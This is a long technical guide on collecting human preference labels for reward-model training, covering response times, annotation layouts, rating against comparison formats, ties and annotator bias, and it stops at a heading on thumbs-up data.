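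Choices reveal little about the strength of a preference when almost everyone chooses the same output. With a at 1, people choose A 98.2% of the time at a drift of 2 and 99.8% at a drift of 3. Developers would need hundreds of judgments to tell these drifts apart by counting choices. But the average decision time falls 31%, from 0.48 to 0.33. Time is much less useful for weak preferences. Raising the drift from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the share choosing A from 55% to 60% but shortens the decision by only 1%.

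*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to systems that decide which comparison to ask about next. One example is an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. A skip shows only that a customer didn't want the product, but a very quick skip suggests that they didn't want it at all. For each pair of options, the method codes each choice as +1 or −1 and divides the average of the choices by the average decision time. It then uses linear regression to relate the results to the features of the options.

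The researchers tested the method with three datasets of real choices and response times. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant and simulated that person's answers to new questions. For the same total response time, the method identified the person's favourite option more reliably than one that used choices alone. It also did better than a method that combined the ratio with the score gap from choices, as in the calculation of v above. But each simulated person had a fixed level of caution, so the test didn't include the changes in caution that a deadline might cause. The simulated people also followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, which favours a method built on it.

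Preference datasets for language models rarely contain enough judgments of one pair to calculate an average time. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, replace the average with a prediction. Their method first trains a rough reward model on the choices and predicts how long people will take to decide on each pair. It then trains the final reward model to minimise the average of

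(Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²

where Y is +1 or −1 for the choice, T is the recorded decision time, t is the predicted time, r₀ is the rough estimate of the score gap, and r is the gap that the final model learns. The caution parameter a is set to 1, so on average Y should equal r × t.

The term with r₀ makes the result less sensitive to errors in the predicted time. Without it, predicting times that are 10% too long makes the learned gap about 9% too small. With it, the same mistake causes an error of about 2%, even if the rough gap is 20% off. This helps because it is difficult to predict how long someone will take over a pair they haven't seen.

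Sawarni and colleagues found that using response times along with choices gave lower errors than using choices alone, both in simulations and on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 images that models generated from text prompts. The Pick-a-Pic images and prompts were real, but the researchers simulated the choices and response times with the drift-diffusion model, using a scoring model's ratings of the images. The results show that the method works when response times follow that model, but not whether real annotators' times do.

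### Real annotation times

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tested response times from real annotators of language model outputs. Their method makes weaker assumptions than the drift-diffusion model. It groups comparisons that should have similar timing, such as those from the same annotator, and ranks each group from fastest to slowest. Training then rewards the model, as usual, for scoring the chosen output higher, and also for giving faster choices larger score gaps. Because the method uses only the order within a group, an annotator who always takes twice as long as a colleague doesn't distort the result.

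With simulated response times, ResponseRank matched training on choices alone while using 61–83% as much data. The gain was smallest with noisy times from a drift-diffusion process, where accuracy rose from 76.3% to 77.7% when training used all 50 comparisons. Bad timing data can substantially reduce accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the times so that they carried no information, accuracy fell to 67.2%, well below training without times.

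The real response times came from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers, each with four annotations from a pool of 227 workers. Kaufmann and colleagues grouped the comparisons by annotator and text length to allow for differences in speed and reading time. Response time still performed poorly, and they conclude that it wasn't a useful sign of preference strength in this dataset.

The same method did work with a better signal. When the researchers ranked pairs by how strongly the four annotators agreed, the reward model scored 3.0 percentage points higher on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, than one trained the ordinary way. It also matched the ordinary model's score with about 30% fewer training pairs. That saving is misleading for a developer on a budget, because measuring agreement took four annotations per pair. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or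 clear is cheaper, but it improved the score by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

MultiPref may have been an unusually hard test for response times. Its recorded times included the time annotators spent rating helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, saying how strong their preference was, and justifying their choice. An annotator with a strong preference might choose in seconds and then write a long explanation. The result is therefore a reason to be cautious about using whatever times a platform records, but it doesn't settle whether a cleaner measurement would help.

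### When annotators disagree

Response times might also help when annotators want different things. Suppose seven of ten annotators mildly prefer A, with a drift of 0.5, and three strongly prefer B, with a drift of −2. If a is 1 for everyone, about 52% of their choices will favour A, and an ordinary reward model will score A slightly higher. But the average drift is −0.25, so the group prefers B if strength of preference counts. The three who prefer B decide in about half the time the other seven take.

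*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover that average without knowing who gave which answer. The method gives faster choices more weight. If people follow the drift-diffusion model and are equally cautious (they share the same decision boundary), the weighted choices average out to the true mean preference, even when each person makes only one choice. The method estimates the boundary mostly from the shortest response times.

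The researchers tested it on 13,793 real decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. They summarised preferences as two numbers, one for money and one for delay, and compared the direction of the estimate with the average of estimates made separately for each person. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity was about 0.998 with response times and 0.993 to 0.994 with choices alone, so response times reduced the error in angle from roughly 6.5 degrees to 3.6. Real response times therefore improved the estimate, but both methods were already close, and people can read an offer of money in a moment.

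Applying the method to annotation would be unfair to some annotators. It treats faster choices as stronger preferences, so someone who reads English slowly or thinks carefully would have less influence than a quick, decisive colleague. The researchers acknowledge that caution may vary between people. Careless annotators who click without reading are an even bigger problem, because the method would count their clicks as very strong preferences and use them to estimate the boundary, so developers would have to screen these annotators out first.

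Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, propose using response times to adapt a reward model to a new person. The model is given a few of the person's choices and predicts the next one without retraining. They prove that its predictions can remain wrong even after unlimited examples if it is given only choices, and that adding response times solves the problem. But the proof covers a simplified, single-layer model that can only make a linear calculation from the examples. Under the same assumptions, ordinary logistic regression on enough of the person's choices would recover their preferences, so the result mainly reflects the limits of that model rather than the limits of choices as data.

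### When reading takes longer than deciding

All these methods need the time people spend deciding, but a platform usually records all the time between when the outputs appear and when the person clicks. Researchers call the part not spent deciding non-decision time. Li, Zhang and colleagues assumed that it is the same for every question a person answers, and found that their results hardly changed when they didn't subtract it. The assumption is plausible for options that people take in at a glance, but Sawarni and colleagues point out that with language, non-decision time may depend on the text.

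For long outputs, reading time can easily obscure the link between decision time and preference strength. Suppose a clear preference takes 10 seconds to decide and a close one takes 20, while a short pair takes 30 seconds to read and a long pair takes 120. The close decision on the short pair then takes 50 seconds in total, and the clear decision on the long pair takes 130. If faster responses are treated as stronger preferences, ranking by total time would wrongly rate the close preference as stronger.

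Reading time causes the same problem for methods that divide choices by time. If annotators take 60 seconds to read and 20 to decide, dividing by the total time makes the preference look a quarter as strong as it is. With 120 seconds of reading, it looks a seventh as strong. A reward model trained on these figures would learn that differences between long answers matter less, only because long answers take longer to read.

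Differences between readers can be just as large. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared 60 pairs of stories of roughly 500 words each and rated them on six qualities. The median time per pair ranged from 108 seconds for the fastest annotator to 418 for the slowest. Finishing in 108 seconds means reading more than 550 words a minute, even with no time spent on the ratings. The researchers took the annotators' steady pace as a sign that nobody was rushing, but someone who skims every story would also keep a steady pace.

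Grouping by annotator accounts for differences in speed between people, but predicting reading time from length still leaves a large error. A typical error of 20% on a 120-second pair would be 24 seconds, more than the 10-second difference between a clear decision and a close one. People also decide while they read, so a strong preference can shorten reading time too. For example, an annotator who finds a serious mistake in the second paragraph may stop there. Subtracting the predicted reading time would then give a negative decision time for some of the strongest preferences.

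The questions on the form also affect how long raters take. For *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), raters judged individual answers on qualities such as tone and accuracy. Reading and screening an answer usually took longer than rating its presentation, except for one model whose answers were often shorter. Raters gave high ratings faster than low ones, partly because they had to identify specific problems when they gave a low rating, although the pattern also appeared among ratings that didn't require this. A very low rating can express as strong a judgment as a very high one, so speed in this task partly reflected approval.

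Developers who want to use response times can design the form to make them easier to interpret. They can put the preference question first and stop the clock when the annotator answers it, before any ratings or explanations. They can also show the outputs one at a time and record when the annotator opens and leaves each one, which separates most of the reading from the final decision. With audio, the length of each clip is known, so the time between the end of the last clip and the click may be a cleaner measure of decision time, although listeners can make up their minds before the clip ends.

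Before training on response times, a developer can check whether they indicate preference strength. One way is to have several people judge a sample of pairs, then check whether each annotator chooses faster on pairs with more agreement, comparing only pairs of similar length. Another is to train the reward model once with the real times and once with shuffled ones, as Kaufmann and colleagues did. If the real times do no better than the shuffled ones, or no better than choices alone, the developer should leave them out of training. Echenique and colleagues note that standard preference datasets don't yet record response times. Recording them is still worthwhile, because a developer can't recover them later and doesn't have to use them.

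## Choose the answer format and the screen layout

Developers have to decide what to ask for, such as a choice, a rating or a score on several criteria, and what to put on each screen. Asking for the preference first gives cleaner response times, but rearranging the questions can also change the answers. Some of the evidence comes from people who judged language model outputs, and the rest from people who labelled tweets, translations or paintings.

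### From a layout to a trained model

The clearest test of layout comes from content moderation. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 crowdworkers label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, with each worker randomly assigned to one of five layouts. In every layout, they collected three hate speech labels and three offensive language labels per tweet.

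| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for every tweet, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for every tweet, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators flagged the fewest tweets when both questions shared a screen. They can tick one box in a list and move on, whereas separate screens make them consider each question. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is also the most common layout in practice, because it needs fewer clicks. Annotators called 59.0% of tweets offensive when they answered that question first for the whole batch, but 54.4% when they answered it on a second pass, perhaps because they were tired by then.

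The researchers then trained a separate set of classifiers on the labels from each layout, using BERT, an older and much smaller language model than today's chat models. They tested them on 750 new tweets with labels pooled from the five layouts. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to tweets with and without the label, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The single-screen classifiers did worst on offensive language. Their predictions also matched the other classifiers' less closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement) of 0.68 to 0.75, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 among the other four sets.

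Labels from some layouts were harder for every classifier to predict. Classifiers did not do best on test labels from the layout they were trained on, as they should have if they had learned a different standard from each layout. The layout therefore affected the models, but a developer couldn't have fixed the problem just by training and testing with the same layout.

Reward models may be less sensitive to this kind of shift because they learn the difference between two answers to the same prompt, whereas a classifier learns how often annotators flag a tweet. If a layout makes annotators 5 percentage points less likely to flag either answer, the difference stays roughly the same. The layout would matter more if it changed judgments of only one kind of answer, such as sarcastic ones, or if the developer also used the labels to train a filter for harmful content.

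### Questions that depend on earlier answers

In an earlier experiment, Eckman, Beck and colleagues asked 1,007 people to label the same 20 tweets (*Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, 2022). Some chose among hate speech, offensive language and neither. Others answered one question, and their answer determined whether they saw a second. Kern and colleagues report the resulting rates.

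| Version | Hate speech | Offensive only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question with three options | 41.3% | 40.0% | 81.3% |
| Hate speech first; a "no" opens the second question | 46.6% | 35.4% | 82.0% |
| Offensive language first; a "yes" opens the second question | 39.3% | 33.8% | 73.1% |

Both changes were toward the answer that ended the task. When "yes" ended it, more people called the tweet hateful, and when "no" ended it, fewer called it offensive. Survey researchers call this motivated misreporting (Beck, 2025, *Improving Annotation Quality*). The experiment doesn't prove that annotators were avoiding the extra question, because the order of the questions changed too. But if annotators must answer five more questions whenever they mark a response as harmful, they have a reason to overlook harm. Asking the same number of questions after either answer removes that reason.

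The order of the tweets also mattered. Annotators labelled one group of tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing milder tweets, and 33% of the time after seeing more hateful ones. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. A mediocre model answer might earn a high rating after three terrible ones. Order should affect direct comparisons less, since both answers follow the same earlier items. Beck recommends showing items in random order. This is harder for developers who use active learning, which selects each item based on what would most improve the model.

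### Rating each answer or choosing between two

A developer can ask annotators to choose the better of two answers, or can infer the preference from separate ratings of each answer. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether the two methods lead to the same result on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and thirteen others chose the better answer in each pair or called the two equal. The researchers combined three people's judgments of each answer or pair, and treated equal ratings as a tie. They counted the formats as consistent only if both produced the same winner or a tie.

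| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons disagreed on about 59% of pairs. Three quarters of those disagreements involved a tie in one format. Ratings produced more ties than comparisons (41% against 31%), partly because most answers scored above 4, which left only three points on the seven-point scale to separate them.

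Much of the remaining disagreement probably came from using different people. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement within the comparison format by checking one annotator against the majority of three others, with half credit when only one side called a tie, and got 62.7%. Scoring the two formats against each other in the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0/2, or 63.1%, so changing both the format and the people led to no more disagreement than changing the people alone. The format may still have had an effect, because the combined judgment of three people should be steadier than one person's, but the 60% figure greatly overstates that effect.

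Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) removed this problem in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* by having the same people use both formats. They took 720 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, half concerned with helpfulness and half with harmlessness. Thirty-three graduate students rated single answers from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the two answers or said neither was better. Two students judged each pair.

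| | Same result | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| Two students, both rating | 54% | 14% |
| Two students, both comparing | 59% | 19% |
| One student, rating and comparing | 60% | 12% |

Each student's ratings and comparisons agreed with each other about as often as different students agreed when using the same format. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ratings and comparisons may measure different things. But ordinary inconsistency could explain much of the result, because people also change many of their choices when they repeat the same comparison a few days later. Separating the two explanations would require each student to repeat one of the formats.

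The study also found no evidence that comparisons are more reliable than ratings, which is the usual argument for them. After allowing for chance, agreement between students was 0.40 for comparisons and 0.38 for preferences inferred from ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) got a different result with art experts. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings in both formats, on qualities such as composition and brush technique. The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons, with a Kendall's W of 0.795 against 0.697 for ratings, where 1 means identical rankings. The advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined, so their students may have disagreed about what to judge, a problem that changing the answer format cannot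 fix.

Across a whole collection, direct ratings and comparisons usually agree about which items are good and which are poor. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.85 between experts' direct ratings and scores calculated from people's comparisons. Even when the correlation is high, as with a high ICC, the two formats can still disagree often about pairs of similar quality, which are the hardest for a reward model to learn.

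### What annotators judge an answer against

Annotators who rate a single answer can judge it only against the instructions and their own idea of a good answer, while those who compare two answers look for differences between them. Bansal and colleagues mention a case in which annotators gave denser answers higher ratings but favoured accuracy when comparing. This is plausible when an error is hard to spot. A detailed answer with a wrong date looks impressive alone, but an annotator who also sees an answer with a different date can tell that at least one is wrong.

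The paper's most detailed example shows the opposite pattern. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about peeling, using two characters' names only once each. One answer was a short question without a blank, and the other was a long story that repeated the names and gave away the solution at the end. The raters gave the short answer a combined score of 4 and the long one a 2, citing the broken rules. But two of the three people who compared the answers chose the story, and one of them found the short answer "kind of boring in comparison". Both answers had failed the task, so these two annotators chose the livelier one.

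Neither case shows a general rule about density. Across the human comparisons in the study, preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and ratings didn't rise with length. The safer lesson is that comparisons can hide a failure that both answers share. A developer who needs to know whether an answer followed the instructions should ask about that separately.

### When the format decides which model wins

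Bansal and colleagues also tested how the two formats affect training. They had too few human labels, so they used GPT-3.5 to produce about 71,000 ratings and comparisons, then trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the comparisons. Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. People judged the chosen answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

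| Gain in win rate over an untuned Alpaca answer | People comparing | People rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

The model trained on comparisons was clearly ahead when people compared answers. When they rated answers, the model trained on ratings led by 0.7 points, too small a difference to mean much with 553 instructions. The human evaluations are therefore better evidence that the comparison-trained model lost its large lead than that the winner changed.

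In a further test with GPT-3.5 as the judge, the winner did change with the judging format. When the judge compared answers, the model trained on comparisons won 47.3% of the time and the model trained on ratings won 45.0%. When the judge rated answers, those figures were 42.0% and 46.0%. The training formula can't explain this difference, because the researchers converted the ratings into preferences before training and used the same formula for both reward models. But GPT-3.5 supplied the training labels in both tests, so the format of human labels may affect a model less.

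A developer who uses comparisons for both training and evaluation may overestimate how much a model has improved. They can check for this by also collecting ratings on part of the evaluation set, which takes little extra work.

### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric breaks quality into criteria and assigns points to each. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubrics with direct choices on 30 realistic legal tasks, such as drafting replies to the arguments in a brief. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels of quality, labeled excellent, good and intermediate. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three on a rubric written by legal experts or compared them in pairs. Fifty-one lawyers provided 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

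| | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| How often the intended better answer won | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The correlations differ far more than the win rates because each correlation combines all the judgments on a task. Every task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels. If each judgment is independently right 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. At 54.2%, the majority is right only about 64% of the time. Most preference datasets have only one judgment per pair, so the win rates are the better guide to them.

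Rubrics also took nearly five times as long as comparisons. A lawyer has to score both answers to produce one preference, which takes about 9.5 minutes.

Much of the success of the lawyers' comparisons may have been due to length, because the better answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker answers to reverse the length difference, then collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the comparisons' 16.9-point advantage over chance. Removing that share leaves a win rate of about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54%. The estimate assumes that being longer helps a better answer as much as being shorter hurts it. Length can also be part of legal quality, since a careful answer covers more exceptions. But a reward model trained on these comparisons could learn to reward length even where it adds nothing.

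The rubrics may have done badly because they weren't designed to measure the qualities the researchers varied, such as depth and nuance. Experts had written them for the original tasks, and on about three quarters of the criteria, answers from different levels received the same score. A rubric designed to detect these differences might do better. Rubrics also show where an answer lost points, which a choice doesn't.

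Annotators can instead compare two outputs on each criterion separately. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a report on designing public spaces, describes how 18 people compared pairs of images this way, moving a slider towards the better image for each criterion. Six criteria on one screen tired them, so the designers showed three chosen at random for each pair. The report includes no test of whether this improved the labels. For model answers, the same approach could record that A is clearer and B more accurate without the work of filling in a full rubric.

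### Both answers at once or one at a time

Comparisons differ from ratings in both the question they ask and the layout, which puts both answers in view. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) separated these two differences by changing the layout while keeping the task the same. Professional translators marked errors in machine translations, seeing either one translation at a time or two side by side. The same three people judged each translation in both layouts.

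| | One at a time | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the better translation, Chinese to English (alpha) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Agreement on the better translation, English to German (alpha) | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Shared errors marked consistently, Chinese to English | 27% | 68% |
| Shared errors marked consistently, English to German | 45% | 79% |

Translators who saw both translations side by side were much more likely to mark the same mistake in each. Their consistency also rose by about 20 percentage points between translations they had not seen together, so practice with pairs may have sharpened their standards generally. In a third setup, translators chose the better translation instead of marking errors. Agreement was 0.24 in both languages, no better than when they marked errors side by side, but Song and colleagues estimate that choosing cost about a third less than marking errors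 one translation at a time.

These results favour showing both answers together, even if the form asks for separate ratings. The benefit may shrink as answers get longer. The passages averaged 32 words in one language pair and 72 in the other, and in the side-by-side layouts agreement was highest for the shortest passages. An annotator has to read two 800-word answers one after the other, even when they appear side by side. Developers could help by lining up matching parts of the answers or highlighting where they differ, although highlighting might draw attention to small differences in wording.

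Annotators have to hear audio answers one after the other, which may cause a recency effect. Position could also affect their choices when answers appear side by side, so developers should randomise which one goes on the left.

A screen can also hold more than two answers. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2022 experiment that randomly assigned people to one of six interfaces for judging text summaries or edited photographs. The 360 participants whose results were analysed took longer to judge lists of several options than pairs, but not longer per option. The researchers recommend letting people rank several options and indicate how far apart they are.

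If the same held for model answers, ranking four answers would take about twice as long as comparing two and would imply six preferences instead of one. Those six are not independent, because misreading one answer affects three of them. A ranking prevents contradictions such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but such contradictions can be useful because they show the developer that the answers are close or that the annotator is judging different pairs by different standards.

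### Ties and "can't say"

Without a tie option, annotators have to choose at random when two answers seem equal. With one, the developer has to decide what a tie means in training. Bansal and colleagues dropped ties, which removed nearly half of GPT-3.5's comparisons. Suppose 100 people judge each of two pairs:

| | Prefer A | Prefer B | Tie | Gap if ties are dropped | Gap if ties count as half |
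|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Second pair | 7 | 3 | 90 | 0.85 | 0.08 |

Dropping ties makes the pairs look the same, although almost everyone judged the two answers in the second pair equal. Counting each tie as half a vote for each answer keeps that information, and most reward model training can use it by setting the target probability for each tie to 50%.

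A more exact method treats a tie as a third outcome. Zhao and colleagues used a version of the Bradley–Terry model that does this. If d is the gap between the scores of A and B, then

P(tie) = ν/(exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + ν)

where ν measures how readily annotators call a tie. If ν is 1, they call a tie 33% of the time when the scores are equal, 24% when the gap is 2 and 12% when it is 4. Some people declare ties much more readily than others, so a developer with enough data can estimate ν separately for each annotator.

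"Can't say" needs its own button, separate from "tie". A tie is evidence that two answers are about equally good, but an annotator who can't follow two answers about tax law has no opinion on which is better. If the form offers only "tie" for both cases, the reward model will learn that difficult answers differ little in quality. The developer should leave "can't say" labels out of training and can send those pairs to someone with the right expertise.

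Annotators can also use either option to save effort, as survey respondents can with "no opinion". Beck notes that a "don't know" label avoids forcing people into an unsuitable choice but may encourage them to stop at the first doubt, and that its value remains unclear. Bansal's form told annotators to use the tie option sparingly, but such a warning may push people into choices they don't believe in. Requiring a short reason for "can't say" makes it less tempting as a way to save time. For ties, a better check is to include a few pairs with an obvious winner and see who calls them equal.

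### Sliders, labelled points and small screens

Each point on a five- or seven-point scale can have a description, such as "correct but incomplete", which gives annotators some common standard. A slider records smaller differences and produces fewer exact ties, but some of those differences are noise, since few people can explain why an answer deserves 71 rather than 68. Tick marks on a slider may also draw answers toward them, which is why Ou and colleagues left them off their questionnaire. Labels matter most when the developer needs to know what a score means, while a slider's extra detail is more useful when only the order of two answers counts.

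People differ in how they use both kinds of scale. A common correction, which Song and colleagues applied to error scores, subtracts each person's average from their ratings and divides by their standard deviation. A 10-point gap between two answers becomes 0.5 for someone whose ratings have a standard deviation of 20, as does a 5-point gap for someone whose standard deviation is 10. The correction is fair only if annotators receive answers of similar quality. Otherwise, it would raise the ratings of someone who happened to get mostly poor answers, even if those ratings were accurate.

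Reference answers can also fix the scale. Zhao and colleagues chose paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on as anchors, then used comparisons to place the others around them. Two statistical methods gave scores that differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale with anchors and 0.28 without them. A developer could do the same with a few model answers that illustrate each point on the scale.

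Annotators on phones may not see the layout the designer tested. Two 300-word answers fit side by side on a monitor, but on a phone they usually appear one above the other, so the annotator has to scroll between them and compare them from memory. Song's results suggest that annotators would mark shared errors less consistently in this layout. Sliders are also harder to place with a thumb, but this matters less because slipping by a millimetre on a 6-centimetre track changes a 100-point rating by less than 2 points.

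These predictions about phones extrapolate from how the layout changes. Comparing existing labels from phones and computers wouldn't test them properly, because annotators choose their own device. Developers can instead randomly assign annotators who own both to use one or the other. Until then, a sensible precaution is to require a large screen for long answers and record the device and window size with every label.

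### Choosing a format from the use of the labels

The developer should first decide what calculation or decision will use the labels.

| Use of the labels | Format | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Training a reward model on pairs | A side-by-side choice, with a tie option and a separate "can't say" | Check whether longer answers win too often |
| Filtering out answers below a minimum standard | A rating on a labelled scale | Give every annotator the same reference answers |
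| Finding out what a model does badly | A rubric or error marking, with another answer in view | Add an overall choice, since the criteria may miss something |
| Ordering many answers to one prompt | A ranking that allows ties | Treat the implied pairs as related, not as separate evidence |
| Measuring whether training helped | Comparisons, with ratings on part of the set | Don't rely only on the format used for training |

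A form can ask a separate question for each use of the labels. For example, someone who wants to train a reward model and also filter out bad answers could ask annotators which of two answers is better, and then whether each is acceptable. This takes less time than rating both answers on several scales, and it identifies pairs in which the better answer is still bad.

Next, the developer should try the form on the longest answers in the collection, using the smallest screen that annotators may have. If both answers don't fit, the developer can shorten them, require a larger screen or accept that people will read one after the other. A pilot can then show how long each judgment takes and how often people choose a tie or "can't say". If ties are very common, the answers may be too similar to be worth comparing, and sampling more varied ones would help more than removing the tie button.

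The layout should stay fixed once the main collection begins, because a later change would mix labels made under different conditions. If a change is unavoidable, the developer can run both versions for a while with random assignment and store the version number with each label. Saving a screenshot of every version lets later users of the data see what annotators saw.

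## Decide who is present: observers, the model itself and machine suggestions

Annotators may answer differently depending on who they think will see their choices. In the survey experiments, people presented themselves more favourably to an interviewer than on the web, but the questions were about their own lives and attitudes. It's unclear how much the same bias affects preference labels, because experiments that randomly vary annotators' anonymity or monitoring are hard to find. The argument that it does affect them is based mostly on what annotators stand to gain or lose.

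### Who sees the labels

The employer has the most power over annotators. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, describes how researchers screen annotators and keep only those who agree closely with experts. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reports a survey of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers worried about their approval rates, because many employers hire only people with very high ones, and they resented losing pay when an employer rejected their work without a reason. Workers in this position have good cause to choose the answer they expect the reviewer to choose.

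Screening can narrow the data even if every annotator is honest. Suppose applicants must match the experts on at least 16 of 20 trial pairs. Someone who agrees with the experts 90% of the time has a 96% chance of passing, while someone who agrees 70% of the time has a 24% chance. This removes careless people if the trial pairs have right answers, but if the pairs are matters of taste, it removes people with different tastes and teaches the rest that agreeing with the experts is rewarded.

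The platform also collects information about its workers. *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021), a paper on the ethics of crowdsourcing, points out that subjective labels reveal something about the people who give them, and that Mechanical Turk automatically records how long workers take. The paper rates the risk from objective labelling as low.

Annotators may affect each other's feedback if they share an office or can see each other's agreement scores. *Employer Expectations, Peer Effects and Productivity* (2010) describes field experiments on how employers and peers affect image labelling. However, the researchers counted the labels people added without judging their quality, so the experiments can't show whether an audience changes what annotators say.

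Feeling watched may also make people more careful. In a small study of *LabelAId* (2024), an AI tool that intervenes while crowdworkers label, 8 of the 17 people who used it felt observed, compared with none in the control group. The tool's users did better work, and the researchers speculate that a sense of scrutiny contributed. But the tool also gave them feedback, which could explain the improvement by itself.

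### Which judgments an audience could change

Social desirability bias can arise only when annotators privately prefer one answer but think others would approve of a different one. This is much more likely when they judge refusals than when they compare a program that runs with one that crashes. An annotator might find it patronising when a model won't explain the risks of mixing two recreational drugs, but choose the refusal because preferring the explanation could look irresponsible. On political questions, the direction of the bias may depend on the annotators' colleagues, since people in conservative and progressive offices would feel pressure to hide different views. Anonymity should matter most for judgments like these.

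Even a moderate amount of hiding could do more harm than the same amount of carelessness, because it always pushes the same way. If a share s of annotators privately prefer the answer that looks bad, and a share h of those people hide it, the recorded share is

s′ = s(1 − h)

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the explanation of the drug risks, but 30% of that group choose the refusal instead. The recorded share choosing the explanation is then 49%, and the gap that a reward model learns between the two responses falls from 0.85 to −0.04. If 30% of all annotators had reversed their choices at random, 58% would still have chosen the explanation.

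### Politeness towards the model

An annotator who talks to a model and then rates it might also be polite to it. In 1994, Clifford Nass and colleagues reported that people were polite to computers. Their participants took a short lesson and a test on a computer, which displayed praise for its own teaching. They then rated the computer's performance, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, but each group had only ten people.

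*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people and found no difference, with both groups averaging 5.7. This result clearly contradicts the original difference of around one and a half standard deviations. A small effect is still possible, because the margin of error was about a third of a standard deviation in either direction, and most mode effects in surveys are smaller than that. Heyselaar also notes that participants may have assumed the two computers were connected and been polite on both.

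Neither experiment used anything like a modern chatbot. The computer avoided the word "I" and had no voice or face, whereas a chatbot may apologise and thank the user for their patience. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a current chatbot. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts, but does not show, that people will still treat chatbots as social partners, because the technology is new and gives stronger social cues than a desktop computer.

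Heyselaar also thinks the effect depends on novelty. Some studies found it with devices that were new at the time, such as a voice-activated navigation system in 2005, and others failed to find it with robots in 2021. However, the failures also include a text chatbot from 2003, when the technology was still unfamiliar. If novelty does matter, people who rate chatbots all day should be among the first to stop being polite to them. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites evidence that people become less polite during an interaction with AI, and that this happens faster than it does between humans. That evidence concerns their wording, though, and someone who has stopped typing "please" might still give generous ratings.

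A developer can avoid most of the risk by asking for the rating on a separate form with a neutral question. When the chatbot itself asks "How did I do?", the situation is close to the one Nass set up.

### Rating one's own conversation or someone else's

If participants in PRISM had been polite to the models, their ratings should have been higher than those of outsiders. The outside readers' ratings in Broukhim's study were within half a point of the participants' on average, so there is no sign of a large effect. But participants may also have been stricter because they knew what they had wanted, and this could have offset any politeness.

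Users know things that a transcript leaves out. Someone who asks about back pain may have already tried the suggested exercises, and an outsider would credit the answer for advice that is useless to that person. Outsiders have the advantage when the answer flatters the user. Someone planning to leave a steady job to sell candles may enjoy an answer that praises their courage, while an outsider is more likely to notice that it doesn't address how they will pay rent. Users also usually rate advice before trying it, so they can report whether they liked it but not whether it worked.

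A developer can't assume that preferences collected from people at work transfer to the users of a product. Lambert lists this as an open question, and also asks whether repeatedly labelling the same kind of data changes the annotators' own preferences.

### Thumbs-up data and the 2025 GPT-4o update

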